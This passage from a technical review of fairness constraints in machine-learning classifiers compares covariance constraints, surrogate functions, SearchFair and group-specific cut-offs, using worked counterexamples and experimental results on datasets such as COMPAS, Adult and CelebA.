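| | Covariance, without race | 0.642 | 5 | 4 |
| | Covariance, using race | 0.726 | 7 | 7 |
| | Group-specific thresholds | 0.722 | 2 | 6 |
| | Heavier penalties | 0.435 | −71 | 95 |

The thresholds here are those of Hardt, Price and Srebro. "Heavier penalties" is a simple baseline that the authors devised. It finds the mistakes in the group with the higher error rate, then retrains the classifier with larger and larger penalties on them until the gap closes. When it had to close two gaps at once, it overshot badly on both datasets, and on the police data it ended up less accurate than random guessing.

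On COMPAS, the covariance constraint removed most of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. It lowered accuracy by one point but was still two points more accurate than the thresholds. When only false positives were constrained, the thresholds had higher accuracy (0.661 against 0.653) and smaller gaps in both rates. Zafar and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform similarly when both can use race, which seems reasonable. They say the same of a 2018 method by Michele Donini and co-authors, which they could compare only on false negatives. On the police data, Donini's method had an accuracy of 0.737 and a gap of four points, while the covariance method had an accuracy of 0.743 and no gap.

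Removing race from the police data lowered accuracy from 0.726 to 0.642 with both constraints, while the gaps in error rates hardly changed. With a constraint on false positives alone, accuracy fell from 0.727 to 0.633. Random guessing would be right half the time on this balanced sample, so the classifier lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing in both cases. Some loss is unsurprising because race is highly informative in this data. Predicting that every white person was armed and every black person was unarmed would be right 61% of the time.

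Small differences in the table mean little. The balanced police sample contains only 160 unarmed white people, so about 48 of them end up in each test set, and misclassifying one more of them raises their false negative rate by two points. The COMPAS test sets are larger, but a gap of two or three points there could still easily be chance.

The 2017 results on COMPAS, where each training set contained half the data, were weaker. The ordinary classifier had almost the same accuracy (0.668) and the same error rates to within a point, but applying both constraints left gaps of 3 points in false positive rates and 11 in false negative rates, with an accuracy of 0.661. Group-specific thresholds reduced both gaps to one point, with an accuracy of 0.645. The baseline with heavier penalties slightly outperformed the covariance constraint, with gaps of 1 and 9 points and an accuracy of 0.660. In the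 results from two years later, the same baseline reversed both gaps on the same defendants and lost five points of accuracy.

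## Does zero covariance mean equal acceptance rates?

Zero covariance means that two groups have the same average score, but their acceptance rates can still be very different. Groups can also have equal acceptance rates with very different average scores. The two measures agree when the groups' score distributions have the same shape and spread. Later researchers have shown how large the disagreement can be and have proposed surrogates that follow acceptance rates more closely.

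### Counterexamples in both directions

Take two groups of four applicants, and suppose a bank accepts everyone with a score above zero.

| | Scores | Mean score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | 75% |
| Group 1 | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | 25% |

The means are equal, so the covariance is zero, but the ratio in the p%-rule is only 33%. In group 0, one applicant far below the boundary offsets three who are just above it. Larger groups allow more extreme cases. If 99 members of group 0 score 1 and the hundredth scores −99, and group 1 has the same scores with the signs reversed, the covariance is still zero, but the acceptance rates are 99% and 1%.

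Acceptance rates can also be equal when the covariance is not zero. If two applicants in one group have scores of −1 and 1, and two in the other have scores of −1 and 9, the bank accepts half of each group, but the mean scores are 0 and 4. The covariance is 0.25 × 4 = 1, so a limit of c = 0.1 rules out this classifier even though its p% ratio is 100%.

This contradicts the 2017 paper, in which Zafar and colleagues wrote that if a classifier satisfies the 100% rule, the covariance will be approximately zero "for a sufficiently large training set". A larger training set does not help, because a thousand copies of each of the four applicants would give the same covariance of 1. The statement would be true if the whole score were statistically independent of the group, but equal acceptance rates make only its sign independent. In their 2019 article, Zafar and colleagues acknowledge only the converse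 problem, that zero covariance does not guarantee equal rates.

*Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives a similar pair of examples. In one, the average distances from the boundary are equal but the acceptance rates differ by 25 percentage points. In the other, the acceptance rates are equal but the average distances differ by 0.5. A bank may therefore deploy an unfair classifier because its covariance is zero, or lose accuracy because the constraint excludes a fair classifier that is more accurate.

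### When the two measures agree

Suppose that group 1's scores have the same distribution as group 0's, but shifted up or down by a fixed amount. If the means are equal, the shift is zero, so the acceptance rates are equal at every cut-off. Equal acceptance rates also imply equal means, as long as some applicants score close to the cut-off. The covariance is therefore a good stand-in for the gap in acceptance rates here.

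The agreement no longer holds if one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. In the table, both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same mean, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The covariance is zero in every row.

| Mean score of both groups | Acceptance rate, narrow group | Acceptance rate, wide group | p% ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
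| −1 | 16% | 31% | 51% |
| −2 | 2% | 16% | 14% |

A difference between groups in the spread of scores therefore matters less for a lender that accepts about half its applicants than for an employer that hires one in fifty. Such differences can easily arise. For example, a bank with detailed records on one group and thin records on another can tell good risks from bad in the first group but will give most members of the second a middling score.

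### The covariance constraint as a bound on the step function

Olfat and Aswani derived the covariance constraint in a different way, which shows how little it guarantees. They started from the step function that turns scores into decisions. It equals 1 for positive scores and 0 for the rest. If every score s lies between −M and M, the straight line 1 + s/M is never below the step, and the line s/M is never above it. Using the upper line for group 1 and the lower line for group 0 gives

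rate₁ − rate₀ ≤ 1 + (m₁ − m₀)/M,

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean scores.

Suppose a bank wants the rates to differ by at most Δ. It could make sure of this by requiring the right-hand side to be at most Δ, which means

m₁ − m₀ ≤ M(Δ − 1).

Ruling out a gap in the other direction would also require m₀ − m₁ ≤ M(Δ − 1). But M(Δ − 1) is negative for any Δ below 1, and m₁ − m₀ and m₀ − m₁ cannot both be negative, so the two conditions, taken literally, exclude every classifier. Olfat and Aswani avoid this by replacing M(Δ − 1) with a number d that the user chooses. This gives the covariance constraint, but d has no fixed relation to Δ. When the means are equal, the bound shows only that the acceptance rates differ by at most 100 percentage points, which is true of any two rates.

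To tighten the constraint, they also limit the difference between the variances of the two groups' scores. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, equal means and variances make the distributions identical, so the acceptance rates are equal at every cut-off.

The variance constraint is not convex. A score's variance is a quadratic function of the weights, and the difference between two such functions usually curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Olfat and Aswani separate these directions using the eigenvectors of the difference between the groups' covariance matrices, which turns the constraint into a difference of two convex functions. They then solve the problem iteratively, as Zafar and his co-authors do for error rates, starting from the solution with equal means and adding a penalty, μ, for unequal variances. The procedure converges to a local minimum.

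They compared this method with the plain covariance constraint on 6,497 wines, grouped into white and red, and on 1,000 German credit customers, grouped into renters and homeowners. They measured unfairness as the largest gap in acceptance rates at any cut-off. Small increases in μ often improved both fairness and accuracy, while large ones usually made the classifier fairer but less accurate.

However, matching the variances does not rule out the first counterexample. The two groups' scores, 1, 1, 1, −3 and −1, −1, −1, 3, both have a variance of 3. They differ in skewness, because one group's outlier is below the boundary and the other's is above it. One could also constrain the third moments, but each additional moment makes the problem harder to solve, and two different distributions can agree on any finite number of moments.

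### Upper and lower surrogates

Zhang and colleagues wanted a convex problem that would still guarantee a limit on the true gap in acceptance rates. They rewrote the gap as the share of group 1 that the classifier accepts, plus the share of group 0 that it refuses, minus 1. They then replaced the step function with a convex surrogate to limit how far the gap can rise above zero, and with a concave one to limit how far it can fall below. Both constraints are convex, so the whole problem is too. Using one curved surrogate for both would have produced a convex-concave program.

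The experiments use max(0, 1 + s) as the convex surrogate, which is never below the step, and min(1, s) as the concave one, which is never above it. The true gap therefore lies between the two surrogate gaps. In the first counterexample, the true gap is 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5. The upper surrogate gap is 1 and the lower one is −2, so the bounds are correct but too loose to be useful.

The paper tightens the bounds by working out the largest gap that any classifier could produce from the available features. The classifier with the largest gap accepts exactly those types of applicants who are more common in the better-off group. If even this gap is acceptable, no constraint is necessary. In the paper's example, 51 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women have high grades, so a college that looks only at whether grades are high or low cannot produce a gap of more than three percentage points. The largest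 possible gap is 0.516 in the Dutch census data and 0.967 in the Adult data.

The tighter bounds hold under three conditions:

- The upper surrogate must be convex and have a positive slope at zero.
- The lower surrogate must be concave and have a positive slope at zero.
- For every type of applicant that is more common in one group, the decision that reduces the gap must also allow a strictly lower value of the upper surrogate. The lower surrogate must meet the mirror image of this condition.

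Many familiar functions meet these conditions, including squared and exponential ones. But the bounds for max(0, 1 + s) and min(1, s) can't give a useful guarantee. At any score, the first function exceeds the second by at least 1. The surrogate gap contains one such term for each group, so the upper and lower surrogate gaps are always at least 2 apart. If G is the largest possible gap, the tightening moves each bound inwards by 1 − G, which leaves them at least 2G apart. To guarantee a true gap between −τ and τ, both bounds have to fit into an interval of width 2τ, which is impossible if τ is less than G. If τ is at least G, the guarantee is unnecessary because no classifier can have a gap larger than G.

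Lohaus and colleagues found the same problem when they tested the method on simulated data. No linear classifier could satisfy both constraints unless the permitted gap was above 1.13, and a gap in acceptance rates cannot exceed 1.

Zhang and colleagues still obtained good results by treating the two limits as adjustable settings. On the Adult and Dutch data, they reached much smaller gaps than the covariance constraint or the convex-concave version did. They suggest this is because the linear surrogate is too inaccurate and the convex-concave solver stops at local optima. Their surrogates may well work better than the covariance in practice, but the bounds cannot be the reason.

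### How the relaxations fail

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, by Lohaus and colleagues, is the most thorough test of these methods. They use "relaxation" to mean an easier constraint that replaces the true one. They tested the covariance constraint, a nearly identical one by Michele Donini and co-authors, the convex-concave constraint, and the surrogates of Zhang and colleagues.

The covariance does not depend on the cut-off, and their simulated data show how much this matters. They drew 600 people with two features from five bell-shaped clusters, and looked at classifiers that accept everyone above a sloping line. The cluster centres they give imply that the covariance is zero only if the line rises by half a unit for each unit to the right (assuming that the two clusters that make up one group's positive class are equally large). Its height is free, and it changes the acceptance rates a great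 deal:

| Height of the line where it crosses the vertical axis | Acceptance rate, protected group | Acceptance rate, other group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 43% |
| 1.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 24% | 13% |

All three classifiers have zero covariance. The first favours one group, the second treats them equally and the third favours the other group.

Donini and co-authors proved that, for their version, the true gap is at most the relaxed gap plus an error term that depends on how far the scores are from +1 and −1. Lohaus and colleagues point out that this error term is not convex, so training cannot keep it small, and that one can calculate it only once the classifier exists. By then, one can calculate the true gap directly.

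They also found that the constraint has almost no effect on flexible classifiers. They trained kernel classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult data, varying the fairness threshold and the strength of regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model simple. With weak regularisation, changing the fairness threshold did not change the gap in acceptance rates. A flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing a few people's scores by a large amount, which equalises the groups' mean scores but leaves nearly all decisions unchanged. The first counterexample works the same way, with one extreme score in each group.

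The convex-concave constraint replaces each score s with min(0, s), so that only people below the boundary count. Lohaus and colleagues adapted it from error rates to acceptance rates and found that it tracks the true gap better than the covariance does, but still not closely. The first counterexample satisfies this constraint too, despite unequal acceptance rates, because the average of min(0, s) is −0.75 in both groups. If all eight applicants would have repaid, the same scores satisfy the constraint on false negatives exactly, even though the false negative rates are 25% and 75%.

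### SearchFair

Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, uses a relaxation to steer the training and measures the true gap to decide when to stop. It minimises

loss + λ × relaxed gap + β × regularisation.

The relaxed gap keeps its sign. A positive value means that the classifier favours group 1, so as λ grows, training pushes harder against group 1 and eventually starts to favour group 0. Somewhere in between, the gap must be zero. The algorithm finds this point by repeated halving:

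1. Train one classifier with λ = 0 and another with λ = 1, and check that they favour different groups. If they do not, choose a wider range or a different relaxation.
2. Train a classifier with λ halfway between the two values and measure its gap in acceptance rates.
3. Replace whichever end of the range favours the same group, and go back to step 2. Ten rounds reduce the range to about a thousandth of its original width.
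4. Return whichever of the two remaining classifiers has the smaller gap.

The guarantee relies on a theorem that the true gap changes continuously with λ. The theorem requires the training problem to be strongly convex, which the usual squared penalty on the weights ensures, and the relaxation to be bounded, which it is if the features are bounded. It also requires that almost nobody has a score of exactly zero. The remaining conditions are technical and hold for linear and kernel classifiers on ordinary data.

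Any convex relaxation will do, even an inaccurate one, if it moves the gap from one side of zero to the other. The experiments used the surrogates of Zhang and colleagues, but the signed covariance would also work whenever it passes the check in step 1.

The theorem applies to the true gap in the population, but SearchFair measures the gap in the training sample. There, the gap moves in small jumps as people cross the decision boundary, and the classifier may do less well on new people. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an accurate classifier. A separate proof shows that a fair and accurate kernel classifier exists if people with the same label resemble each other enough and this is equally true in both groups.

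### Results on real data

The experiments compared the methods on six datasets, with the sensitive attribute removed from the features and perfect fairness required. They used a linear kernel and an RBF kernel, which allows curved boundaries of almost any shape. Each method used the regularisation that gave it the best accuracy. Each table cell gives the gap in acceptance rates on test data, in percentage points, followed by the error rate, both averaged over ten runs.

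| Data and kernel | No constraint | Covariance limit of zero | SearchFair | Same decision for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 25 / 16% | 21 / 16% | 2 / 19% | 0 / 48% |
| CelebA, rbf | 20 / 15% | 17 / 15% | 1 / 17% | 0 / 48% |
| Adult, linear | 25 / 19% | 0 / 24% | 0 / 24% | 0 / 24% |
| Adult, rbf | 21 / 18% | 20 / 18% | 1 / 24% | 0 / 24% |
| Dutch census, linear | 17 / 19% | 3 / 23% | 2 / 23% | 0 / 48% |
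| Dutch census, rbf | 16 / 19% | 13 / 20% | 2 / 23% | 0 / 48% |
| COMPAS, linear | 20 / 34% | 3 / 42% | 3 / 45% | 0 / 46% |
| COMPAS, rbf | 20 / 32% | 12 / 35% | 7 / 40% | 0 / 46% |
| Communities and crime, linear | 65 / 16% | 15 / 27% | 1 / 33% | 0 / 34% |
| Communities and crime, rbf | 67 / 14% | 45 / 20% | 2 / 32% | 0 / 34% |

The sixth dataset, German credit, had a gap of only about five points to begin with, and no method improved it noticeably.

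The clearest case is CelebA, which describes about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The task is to use 38 labels, such as "bald" or "eyeglasses", to predict whether the person is smiling. With a linear kernel, the covariance constraint reduced the difference between men's and women's mean scores from 0.51 to 0.02, but the gap in acceptance rates fell only from 25 points to 21. SearchFair reduced that gap to two points, while the mean scores still differed by 0.42. So both halves of the counterexample occur in real data, and with a simple classifier.

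On the Adult and Dutch data, the constraint worked with the linear kernel but barely worked with the rbf kernel, as expected from the argument about flexible models. On COMPAS, overfitting also contributed to the failure with the rbf kernel. The constraint required equal mean scores in training, but the means differed by 0.24 on the test data, so a better surrogate alone would not have fixed the problem.

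SearchFair's small gaps often came with a large loss of accuracy. On the Adult data, its error rate was the same as that of a classifier that gives everyone the same decision, and on the communities data it was only one or two points lower. On COMPAS with a linear kernel, the covariance constraint achieved the same gap with fewer errors. SearchFair's advantage is most convincing on CelebA and on the Dutch data with the rbf kernel, where it closed the gap and remained far more accurate than a constant classifier.

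The authors also tested equal opportunity, which requires equal false negative rates. On CelebA with a linear kernel, the covariance method adapted to this criterion left a gap of 22 points, and SearchFair left a gap of 1. But on the communities data, where training used only 1,500 examples, SearchFair left gaps of 14 points with the linear kernel and 30 with the rbf kernel, no better than the covariance method's 12 and 30. These last gaps are hard to reconcile with the authors' statement that SearchFair always gets very close to zero.

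### Surrogates that follow the step more closely

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) examined the sources of surrogate error in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*. For each person, the error is the difference between the decision (1 or 0) and the value the surrogate assigns. The covariance uses the score itself as that value, so an accepted applicant with a score of 10 contributes an error of 9. The total error depends on the average of these individual errors in each group.

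A few extreme scores can therefore dominate the covariance. Yao and colleagues trained logistic regression with the covariance constraint and counted the people whose scores lay unusually far from the decision boundary. These outliers made up 7.6% of the Adult data, 5.1% of COMPAS and 0.8% of the Bank data, and almost all of them had received the positive decision. Yao and colleagues also link the outliers to instability, because the surrogate gap can change a lot depending on which outliers a sample includes.

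Their remedy is an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid σ(ws) = 1/(1 + exp(−ws)), which lies between 0 and 1 and gets steeper as w increases. With w = 1, a score of 2 counts as 0.88 of an acceptance, and with w = 5 it counts as 0.99995. As w grows, the curve approaches the step function. When w is very small, the curve is almost straight over the range of actual scores, and the surrogate behaves like the covariance.

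Because the curve is bounded, a small surrogate gap does limit the true gap in acceptance rates. If everyone's surrogate value is within γ of their actual decision, each group's average is off by at most γ. So if the surrogate gap is at most ε, the true gap is at most ε + 2γ. With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.05, the acceptance rates differ by at most 12 percentage points.

Both papers that state this result give a constant that is too small. Yao and colleagues give ε/2 + γ, and Khatti and colleagues restate the theorem with ε + γ. Suppose a classifier accepts everyone in one group, with surrogate values of 0.9, and rejects everyone in the other, with values of 0.1. Then ε = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, so the two formulas allow a gap of at most 0.5 and 0.9, but the true gap is 1. The corrected bound is still useful, and no similar bound is available for the covariance, whose error has no upper limit.

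A steep sigmoid is almost flat away from the boundary, which makes it harder to optimise, the same problem that acceptance rates have. Yao and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that allows a limited number of people to have surrogate values further from their decisions, so that w can be moderate. On the Adult, Bank and COMPAS data, their adjustable sigmoid gave smaller gaps than the covariance and other unbounded surrogates, with similar accuracy and less variation between runs.

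Yao and colleagues also devised a "balanced surrogate", which corrects an existing surrogate during training. It multiplies one group's surrogate values by a factor that is reset after each round of training so that the surrogate gap equals the measured gap. This made classifiers trained with the covariance and other unbounded surrogates fairer, but sometimes made those trained with bounded surrogates slightly less fair.

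The plain sigmoid with w = 1 comes from a 2021 paper by Harry Bendekgey and Erik Sudderth, who also proposed its logarithm as a surrogate. According to Yao and colleagues, Bendekgey and Sudderth's analysis of outliers shows how fairness constraints can make the training loss degenerate but does not bound unfairness. In *SLIDE* (2022), Kim, Ohn and colleagues proposed a computationally tractable surrogate and proved that the trained model satisfies the true constraint as the amount of data grows. This result is stronger than any for the covariance, but because it describes a limit, a bank with a few thousand records cannot use it to determine how large a gap to expect.

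In the most recent of these analyses, published in 2025, Khatti and colleagues imposed the p%-rule as a firm constraint, using a sigmoid and a smoothed version of a step with a sloping middle. Without steepening, the sigmoid fell well short of the requested p% ratio. When they made both curves 50 times steeper, the ratios closely matched those requested on the Adult data and on records of law students. With an 80% ratio, training accuracy was 81.4% on Adult and 90.1% on the law data, and they report similar results on test data.

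A steep surrogate brings these gains but makes the problem non-convex. The problem is then nearly the intended one, but a user may not get the best solution to it, whereas the covariance constraint gives the best solution to a rougher approximation.

### The case for tuning the threshold

Despite these objections, a bank can still vary the covariance threshold c to adjust acceptance rates, as Zafar and colleagues did in their experiments. It can train one classifier for each of twenty values of c, measure the acceptance rates of each on separate data, and choose the most accurate one that passes the 80% rule. Each training run takes little compute because the problem is convex. The bank doesn't need a theorem relating covariance to acceptance rates because it measures the rates directly.

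Khatti and colleagues correctly object that it is not obvious which covariance limit corresponds to a given p% ratio, but this only means that the bank has to search for the right value.

The supplement to *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* provides a stronger reply. Lohaus and colleagues repeated their experiments with two ways of choosing the regularisation and kernel width that considered measured fairness. One discards every setting whose accuracy is below 90% of the best and picks the fairest of the rest. The other keeps the settings with a fairness gap of less than five points and picks the most accurate. Both greatly improved the covariance method, which became as fair as SearchFair on most datasets, and seemed to fix its failures with the rbf kernel. The poor results in the table above therefore come partly from choosing settings by accuracy alone.

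Even with tuning, the covariance method with a linear kernel failed on CelebA for both acceptance rates and false negative rates, and on Adult for false negative rates. Tuning can only select from the classifiers that the constraint produces. On CelebA, none of these was both fair and reasonably accurate, although SearchFair found a linear classifier that was.

Lohaus and colleagues also object in principle that, after such tuning, nobody can tell whether the fairness comes from the constraint or from the other settings. This matters to a researcher comparing constraints, but much less to a bank, which needs a classifier with acceptable rates and can check those rates directly. The bank could also tune the shared cut-off, which does not require knowing anyone's sex or race at decision time. In the simulated data above, raising the cut-off from 0 to 1.25 closes an 18-point gap. However, the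 classifier then accepts fewer people, which may not suit a lender with a fixed amount to lend.

Tuning in this way requires separate datasets for training, choosing the settings and the final check. The final check is needed because the smallest measured gap among twenty classifiers is usually small partly by chance. If the set used to choose the settings has 100 people from the smaller group and the classifier accepts about 30% of them, the standard error of that rate is 4.6 percentage points, so the true gap could be several points even if the measured gap is zero.

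## What is lost by keeping the sensitive attribute out of the decision?

A classifier that does not receive a person's group can equalise acceptance rates only by rewarding features that are more common in one group than in the other. This usually makes it less accurate than separate cut-offs for each group, and can cause it to reject well-qualified members of the group it was supposed to help. However, separate cut-offs require knowing each applicant's group, which is often unknown.

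### Separate cut-offs

Hardt and colleagues leave training unchanged and adjust only the rule that turns the model's scores into decisions. A bank needs past borrowers' scores, groups and outcomes to choose the rule, but only an applicant's score and group to apply it.

Equal acceptance rates are simple to arrange, because the bank can rank each group by score and accept the same share from the top of each list. For equal opportunity, it does the following:

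1. Choose a target, such as accepting 70% of the people who would repay.
2. In each group, find the cut-off that accepts 70% of the past borrowers who repaid.
3. Calculate the profit, try other targets and keep the best one.

Equalized odds is harder because the false positive rates must match too. Lowering a group's cut-off raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate, and the ROC curve plots one against the other. If the two groups' curves never cross, the only cut-offs that give both groups the same pair of rates are those that accept everyone or nobody. The bank then has to add randomness to its decisions about the group it predicts better.

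Suppose a bank's classifier accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default in group 0, but 70% and 30% in group 1. The bank can match the rates by confirming each acceptance in group 0 with probability 5/6 and reversing each refusal with probability 1/6. It then accepts 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20% = 70% of the people in group 0 who would repay, and 5/6 × 20% + 1/6 × 80% = 30% of those who would default. Decisions for group 1 stay the same. If the bank has scores as well as decisions, it can randomize only for people whose scores fall between two cut-offs, accepting everyone above the higher one and refusing everyone below the lower one.

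The resulting classifier performs as badly for every group as for the one it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the lender can recover its profit only by improving its predictions for that group. Until then, some good borrowers in group 0 are randomly denied loans, and nobody in group 1 gains a loan.

They also prove that adjusting a good score gives a nearly optimal result. The ideal score is the true probability of a positive outcome given all the features and the group. If, for every combination of group and outcome, the share of people above any cut-off differs by at most one percentage point between the two scores, the adjusted classifier's expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most about 0.028 above the lowest possible under equalized odds.

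Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute, to see what each criterion costs a lender. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of avoiding default.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each race | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
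| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal acceptance rates | 69.8% |

These figures show what is lost under each fairness criterion when the lender knows everyone's race. They do not show what is lost by keeping race out of the decision, because the single cut-off in the second row has no fairness constraint. Under that cut-off, black people who would repay were much less likely to qualify than white people who would.

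### Why separate cut-offs are more accurate

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, compared separate cut-offs for each group with methods that use the sensitive attribute in training but not in decisions, such as the covariance constraint. They proved that separate cut-offs on P(y = 1 | x, z), the probability of a positive label given the features and the group, are more accurate than any group-blind rule with the same acceptance rate in each group, unless the two make the same decisions.

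The proof counts expected correct decisions. If a person has probability p of a positive label, accepting them is correct with probability p and refusing them is correct with probability 1 − p, so accepting rather than refusing them changes the expected count by 2p − 1. If the number of acceptances in each group is fixed, the count is therefore highest when the rule accepts the people with the highest p in each group, which is what separate cut-offs do.

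Suppose a bank has to accept one more woman to reach the required rate. Accepting a woman with a 45% chance of repaying lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1, while accepting one with a 30% chance lowers it by 0.4. Separate cut-offs for men and women select the first woman, but a group-blind rule may select the second because her other features are more typical of women.

The theorem still holds if the bank can make only a fixed number of loans, or if it must accept everyone in the disadvantaged group whom the ordinary classifier would have accepted.

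But the theorem assumes that the bank knows the true probabilities. As Lipton and colleagues acknowledge, small or unrepresentative datasets can make them hard to estimate. Accuracy here also means agreement with the labels, so the theorem matters less when the labels are biased.

### Inferring the group from other features

If the other features x completely determine the group z, so that z = g(x) for some function g, then any rule f(x, z) equals f(x, g(x)), which takes only x as input. A flexible enough classifier can therefore apply a separate cut-off to each group without receiving the sensitive attribute. A linear classifier can do the same if one column identifies every woman, because a weight on that column adds the same amount to every woman's score.

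In this case, leaving out the sensitive attribute does not reduce accuracy, but it makes no real difference to how the classifier treats people. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a classifier should be no less suspect than one that uses sex openly. They add that group-blind methods give designers a reason to collect features that predict sex but are irrelevant to the job, since these make it easier to equalise the rates.

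Usually the features reveal the group only in part. Menon and Williamson worked out the best group-blind rule for this case. It accepts a person if

P(y = 1 | x) > t + λ(P(z = 1 | x) − b),

where t is the ordinary cut-off, λ sets the strength of the correction, and b is a constant, equal to 0.5 if the groups are the same size and the bank measures fairness by the difference in acceptance rates. The cut-off rises with the probability that the person belongs to group 1.

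Let group 1 be men, with t = 0.5 and λ = 0.2. Applicants whose features suggest a 90% chance of being a man need a probability of repaying above 58%, while those with a 10% chance need one above 42%. If the classifier also receives applicants' sex, P(z = 1 | x) is always 0 or 1, and the cut-offs become 40% for women and 60% for men. A woman whose other features suggest a 90% chance of being a man faces a cut-off of 58% under the blind rule, compared with 40% under the rule that uses her sex.

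This rule also suggests the simple method of training one logistic regression to predict the label and another to predict the group, then combining them. Changing λ requires no retraining. On the German credit data, where the sensitive attribute was being over 25, Menon and Williamson found this method generally competitive with the covariance constraint. At the strictest fairness levels, the method had a lower average of the false positive and false negative rates.

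Later work shows that other formulations also depend on a guess about the group. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair Learning with Wasserstein Barycenters for Non-Decomposable Performance Measures*, found this dependence in the best group-blind classifier with exactly equal acceptance rates. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, extended the result to predictions of quantities such as salaries. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) covers several sensitive attributes at once, with a correction based on a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each group. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) derives optimal rules for decisions with more than two outcomes, with and without access to the attribute.

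Divol and Gaucher also describe a stranger consequence of the best group-blind rules. When an employer using them raises its standards and hires fewer people, it can hire someone it rejected under the lower standard.

### What determines the loss of accuracy

Menon and Williamson also show that the total loss from requiring fairness is the average, over everyone, of |P(y = 1 | x) − t| for people whose decision changes and zero for the rest. Changing a confident decision therefore adds the most to the loss. With t = 0.5, accuracy falls by twice the total loss.

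The loss is large when the features that predict the label also predict the group. In hiring, for example, if men have more experience and experience determines who does well, equalising the rates means overturning many confident decisions. The loss is small when the features that predict the label reveal little about the group, and there is none if the ordinary classifier already meets the fairness requirement.

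If the features reveal nothing about the group, every group-blind classifier has equal acceptance rates. (Lipton and colleagues mistakenly write that only accepting everyone or nobody would equalise the rates in this case.) The extra accuracy lost to group-blindness is therefore likely to be greatest when the features reveal enough about the group to create a gap in acceptance rates, but not enough to identify its members. The loss can be considerable. In Zafar and his co-authors' experiments on police stops, withholding race lowered accuracy by about eight points.

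### Experience and hair length

Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, half of them women. Men have 11 years of experience on average and women have 5. Past hiring depended only on experience, and an applicant with 10.2 years had an even chance of being hired. By the published formulas, an employer that followed this practice would hire about one in seven women and just over half of the men. The data also include hair length, which is greater for women on average and played no part in past decisions.

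The researchers used the code for the covariance constraint to train a classifier on 70% of the applicants, then tested it on the rest. The classifier hired women at 105% of the men's rate, close to the parity the constraint was meant to produce, but it did so by favoring applicants with long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired several men with too little experience because theirs was long.

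This follows from the constraint, which requires the two groups to have equal mean scores. On a scale that goes up to 35, hair length averages 17.5 for women and 7.8 for men. (The printed formula gives the longer hair to the group with more experience, but the text makes clear that the reverse is meant.) The women's lead of 9.7 in hair length therefore has to count as much as the men's lead of 6 years in experience, which makes each unit of hair length worth about 0.62 years of experience.

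| Applicant | Experience | Hair length | Chance of a job under past practice | Score with equal group means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 12 years | 5 | 99% | 12 + 3.1 = 15.1 |
| Man | 9 years | 15 | 5% | 9 + 9.3 = 18.3 |

The constrained classifier ranks the man above the woman. With separate cut-offs, the employer would hire the most experienced women and the most experienced men, and hair length would not matter.

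Deleting the hair length column would be sensible, but it would not solve the problem. The classifier would be left with experience alone, and the constraint could equalise the mean scores only by ignoring experience too. Few employers would record hair length anyway, but real datasets contain many features that are partly relevant to the job and partly a sign of someone's sex, and it is much less obvious which of them to remove.

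### Results on real data

The same researchers then used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers introduced discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as "reject". The remaining features were weak predictors of sex. Given a random man and a random woman, a model trained to tell them apart would rank them correctly only 59% of the time.

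The covariance constraint raised the p% ratio from 71.4% to 77.6% but could not raise it further. It turned 43 admissions into rejections, and five of the rejected applicants were women whose features were more typical of male applicants. At the same accuracy, separate cut-offs achieved a similar ratio of 78.3%, but they could also reach about 100% with a loss of less than one more percentage point of accuracy.

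Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. Each cell gives the p% ratio and, where it varies, the accuracy. The ratio is the protected group's rate divided by the other group's, so it can exceed 100%.

| Data | Sensitive attribute | No constraint | Covariance constraint | Separate cut-offs, same accuracy as the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Sex | 0.85, 31% | 0.85, 29% | 53% |
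| Bank marketing | Marital status | 0.89, 82% | 0.89, 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 0.82, 88% | 0.74, 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | Marital status | 0.87, 65% | 0.86, 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | Marital status | 0.80, 49% | 0.79, 84% | 100% |

Separate cut-offs did clearly better on four datasets and no better on bank marketing, where both methods equalised the rates. The size of the advantage is less certain. Lipton and colleagues report that 29% was the highest ratio they could get with the constraint on the census data, but other researchers, including the constraint's inventors, have used it to close nearly the whole gap on such data, though they lost more accuracy. On the credit card data, the constraint made both accuracy and fairness worse, which suggests a problem with the settings or the software, so the theorem is stronger evidence than this table.

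### Changing the order within a group

With separate cut-offs, a woman never loses out to another woman with a lower score, but under a group-blind constraint she might, as the hiring example shows. The limits that Zafar and his co-authors place on individual losses can protect particular people in the training data but cannot guarantee new applicants the same protection.

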